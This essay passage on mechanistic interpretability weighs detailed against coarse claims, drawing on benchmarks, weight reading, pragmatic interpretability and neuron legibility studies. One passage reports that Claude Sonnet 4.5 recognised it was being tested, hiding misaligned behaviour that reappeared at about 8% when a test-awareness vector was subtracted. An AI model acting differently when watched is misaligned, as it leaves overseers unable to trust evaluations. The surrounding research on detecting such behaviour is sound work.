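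Software can do part of the checking. Joshi and colleagues' eight annotating models made 1,468 classifications for about $139, or less than 10 cents each. At that price, any author could have several models flag strong verbs before submitting a paper, and disagreement between the models would suggest that readers may interpret a sentence differently. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which runs the code behind interpretability research as well as reading the report, and applies it to 30 pieces of work by people and AI agents. Rerunning an experiment can show that a number is wrong or that a conclusion doesn't match the results, but finding a rival explanation that predicts the same number takes a new idea about the network and usually a new experiment.

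## Should researchers ever claim more detail than they can test?

Researchers usually get new ideas about a network by guessing beyond their evidence, so a rule against claiming untested detail could slow research. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that scientists should prefer bold hypotheses, because a hypothesis that rules out more possible results is easier to refute. Researchers can therefore use a bold claim such as "this attention head copies names" to decide what to test next.

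A bold hypothesis can be useful even when it fails. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that language models add two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, carrying a one when the last digits make 10 or more. If so, a model adding 17 and 25 should answer 32 instead of 42 when researchers replace its carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero. They searched for the carry in each layer at two token positions. In Gemma-2 2B the results were at chance. In Llama-3.1 8B the best alignment gave the predicted answer 66% of the time, compared with 46% for swapping the whole vector. They call these results only faint signs of success. The models might hold a carry somewhere else, or they might add through separate pathways, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

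Popper's argument supports claims that go beyond the tests researchers have already run, but only if some experiment could refute them. He also thought that a hypothesis deserves credit only if it has survived tests it could have failed. Finding a plausible explanation is not such a test, since researchers can find plausible explanations for random networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each explanation with explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation.

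When researchers claim more detail than they can test, readers may mistake a conjecture for a finding. Cammarata describes how, in 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier where a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He now says that the network was not storing a car there, because no later neuron uses the combination. Other researchers have since produced superposition in toy networks, so the idea does not depend on this circuit alone. Still, Cammarata and Olah could easily have labelled their interpretation as a guess from one example.

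### Reading the weights

Researchers can also support a detailed claim without intervening, by reading the network's weights. The classic case is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. (In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.) The network represents each input as a set of waves. For inputs a and b and a frequency ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it combines the waves using a school identity:

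cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa × cos ωb − sin ωa × sin ωb

It then gives each candidate answer c a score made up of terms like

cos ω(a + b − c)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency may separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, for example, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network adds the terms for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

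Nanda and colleagues saw these waves in the weights that read the inputs and in those that write the logits. They also found that removing the important frequencies destroyed the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm. The claim is about as detailed as any in the field, and it is well supported because the weights determine how the network would respond to any activity, including activity that no test has produced.

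The result may not hold even for other small networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

Large models raise a further problem, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied in a one-layer transformer. Components communicate through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are components. Take three features that have to share two dimensions, and suppose that each one writes and reads along a single direction:

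(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The connection from one feature to another is the product of their directions, which is about −0.5 for every pair. These connections do nothing if no two features are ever active together, but someone reading the weights would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

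A weight shows what one component would do to another if both were active. Researchers have to run the network on ordinary text to learn whether that happens. For a single head, reading the weights and patching can confirm each other, as with the name movers' copying scores. Nobody has read a whole large model the way Nanda and colleagues read their small one.

### Practising on networks with known mechanisms

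If researchers can't check a method's detailed claims about a real model, they can still check its claims about a network whose mechanism they know. *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of such networks. Each is a transformer trained to respond to swapped activity as a chosen algorithm would, with a penalty for any influence from components outside the intended circuit. These transformers are more like ordinary trained networks than transformers compiled directly from a program are.

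Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the sentences about Mary and John, then used several methods to rank its connections. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measured how far faithfulness was from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better.

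| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The same, in several steps along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
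| Similarity of outputs and inputs, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The best method found most of the known circuit, so these rankings contain information about connections. But the order of the methods changes a lot between columns. Exact patching did best in GPT-2 Small and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change at once. The method without interventions did fairly well on the known circuit, but on the same task in Llama-3.1 8B it scored 0.84, worse than the random ranking's 0.74.

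Part of the disagreement may come from the scores, since finding the right connections and reproducing the behaviour are different goals. The known-circuit column is also noisy. A random ranking should score 0.5 in the long run, but three random rankings averaged 0.44, so a gap of a few hundredths means little. Success on a known network is best treated as a minimum requirement. A failure needs an explanation, but a method that passes may still struggle with backups and interactions that the developers didn't build in.

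The benchmark also includes multiple-choice questions, which a model might answer by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. Alignment search found separate places for these two steps in Gemma-2 2B, with accuracies of 96% and 100% at the best layers. The same kind of search found no carry in that model. So researchers can sometimes confirm a claim about intermediate steps in a model with billions of parameters, but success on one task doesn't predict success on another.

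### Is the detail necessary?

Some researchers prefer to aim for less detail. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with its progress and lists self-repair among the obstacles. It now picks a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task, meaning a task on today's models that should track the real goal.

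The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better. They understood very little of how the model recognises a test.

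Google DeepMind also says that proxy tasks would have saved it time on autoencoders. For much of 2024 the team worked on reconstructing activity more accurately, without knowing how accurate it had to be for any given purpose. The team learned more from testing the concrete prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of data, and finding that they generally didn't.

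Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Its main aim used to be a full account of a model's mechanisms. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to describing models at other levels of abstraction and to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that people investigating misbehaviour often need to know what a model was "thinking" or what in the context drove its decision, and they may be able to find out without a list of neurons.

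The company's natural language autoencoders are a tool for such questions. One copy of the model turns a vector of activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from it. The resulting claims cover a whole vector, which is a coarse unit, but they can be very detailed about its meaning. That detail needs testing as much as any other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they back up their case studies with independent methods.

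Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if we can learn something from it beyond that task. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and some of them may imply failure where it matters. In the Sonnet case, subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from noticing the test, but it may also have weakened the model's restraint, which would raise the rate of misaligned behaviour too. An auditor has to know which, because only the first explanation means that the 8% was there all along. Google DeepMind calls this problem with proxies a core difficulty of such projects. Its example of a bad proxy is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying, which could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

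The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Google DeepMind counts a falsifiable prediction about a mechanism as a proxy task, and Joshi and colleagues accept that working methods may be enough for exploration. The remaining difference seems to be over how much repeated success can stand in for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a detector that catches many unrelated kinds of deception deserves some trust for the same reason. But the Google DeepMind team ultimately wants methods that work on future models, which nobody can sample for testing. Any reason to expect a method to keep working on those models has to come from something other than such tests, and an account of the mechanism is one of the few candidates.

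Others think the pragmatic programme will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that beats those methods will survive, regardless of what it explains. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Google DeepMind leaves room for curiosity but recommends limiting exploration to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task. It expects long-term progress to consist mostly of shorter steps. Neither side offers much evidence about which kind of project has succeeded more often.

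### When the coarser claim is the better explanation

A coarse claim can also be better when researchers could test a finer one. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. It pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was scarlet" is a more precise explanation than "because it was red", but it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one.

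| Thing shown | What the pigeon does | "Because it was scarlet" | "Because it was red" | "Because it was coloured" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Crimson | Pecks | Ignores it | Pecks | Pecks |
| Blue | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Pecks |

Yablo calls a cause like "red" proportional because it includes what makes a difference to the effect and leaves out what doesn't. The philosopher James Woodward restated the idea in terms of interventions. In his version, we should choose the description under which changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect.

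The same applies to neural networks. Suppose again that 12 neurons each add 1 to a margin of 4.5, so that removing any five of them changes the answer. A researcher removes neurons 1 to 5, and the answer changes. "It changed because neurons 1 to 5 were gone" is true but too specific, like "scarlet". "It changed because some neurons were gone" is too general, like "coloured". "It changed because at least five of the 12 were gone" is a better explanation than either, and a researcher can test it by removing a different five, then only four.

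Laura Franklin-Hall and other philosophers have correctly objected that a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, is more detailed than "red" and implies nothing false. Proportionality rules out "scarlet, as opposed to anything else", but it doesn't by itself rule out the full list. The argument against the list has to be that it is long and makes the pattern hard to see. For 12 neurons, the list would have 4,096 entries, and "at least five" replaces all of them. The best description also depends on its use. Someone who wants to edit the model needs to know which neurons to change, so it is useful to name five that work.

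A coarser explanation can predict more than a detailed one, so choosing it is not necessarily cautious. If a scarlet object produces an effect in one trial, explaining the effect by the object's being red predicts that a crimson object would also produce it, which the trial did not test. Explaining it by the object's being scarlet leaves that open. The "red" explanation is coarser about the cause but covers a broader range of inputs. Similarly, a researcher who changes a claim from "these five neurons" to "any five of these neurons" has more to test.

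### Are neurons already legible?

Much of the difficulty in making detailed claims comes from not knowing which units to use. If single neurons already had clear functions, researchers could make claims about them directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that they do, although its title states this as fact.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from images. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was the field's early test bed, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, a single neuron may represent cars in general, while large versions have separate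 neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share a neuron, the small versions should have been harder to interpret.

He reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He thinks a neuron that seems to do several things usually started with one job and then took on related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

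Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one thing or three. He thinks little depends on the exact figure and cares more about why things share a neuron.

His colleagues have tested the idea more systematically. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. They asked three things:

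- **Do weak activations matter?** Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%.
- **Does a short description predict when a neuron fires?** A judge model with the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Does the description capture what the neuron contributes?** When a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what could be undone.

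Comparison with random text is an easy test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, both "Colorado" and "western American states" would separate its texts from random ones, and only near misses, such as passages about Utah, would show which description is right. The simulation is a better test because it puts the description's predictions back into the network, where wrong predictions can harm performance. Tigges and colleagues also had agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions can help find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but it is weaker evidence about what else activates the neuron.

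Other work supports part of the thesis. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. In their second paper, neurons chosen without training steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. MIB found that autoencoder features were no better than "neurons", but this is weaker support than it sounds because MIB counts all single coordinates of hidden vectors as neurons, including those of the residual stream.

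inneratom-ai questions how far the first of the three results generalises. Across 23 models, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one family. In two mixture-of-experts models, part of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

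A description based on ordinary text may also fail on unusual inputs, which are the ones an auditor cares about most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim. A fair test would fix the threshold for weak activations in advance and draw neurons at random. About 860 poles would be enough to estimate a share near 90% to within 2 points, so sampling is the easy part. The judges should also label random directions from the same layers without knowing which are which. If 90% of those seemed to have one main job too, the figure would tell us about the judges.

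Cammarata's explanation of shared neurons needs a different control, because people can find a link between almost any two topics. Researchers could mix pairs of functions from the same neuron with pairs taken from different neurons, and ask judges which pairs are related. They could also look at copies of the model saved during training. If he is right, a neuron's second function should start close to its first and spread outwards, whereas it could appear anywhere if the network packs concepts arbitrarily.

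Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the connections between neurons would be hard to interpret. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons writing to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their outputs have to overlap, and some large weights between neurons may be interference. Clear labels for the 18 "Lion King" neurons also wouldn't show whether another group of neurons would work as well.
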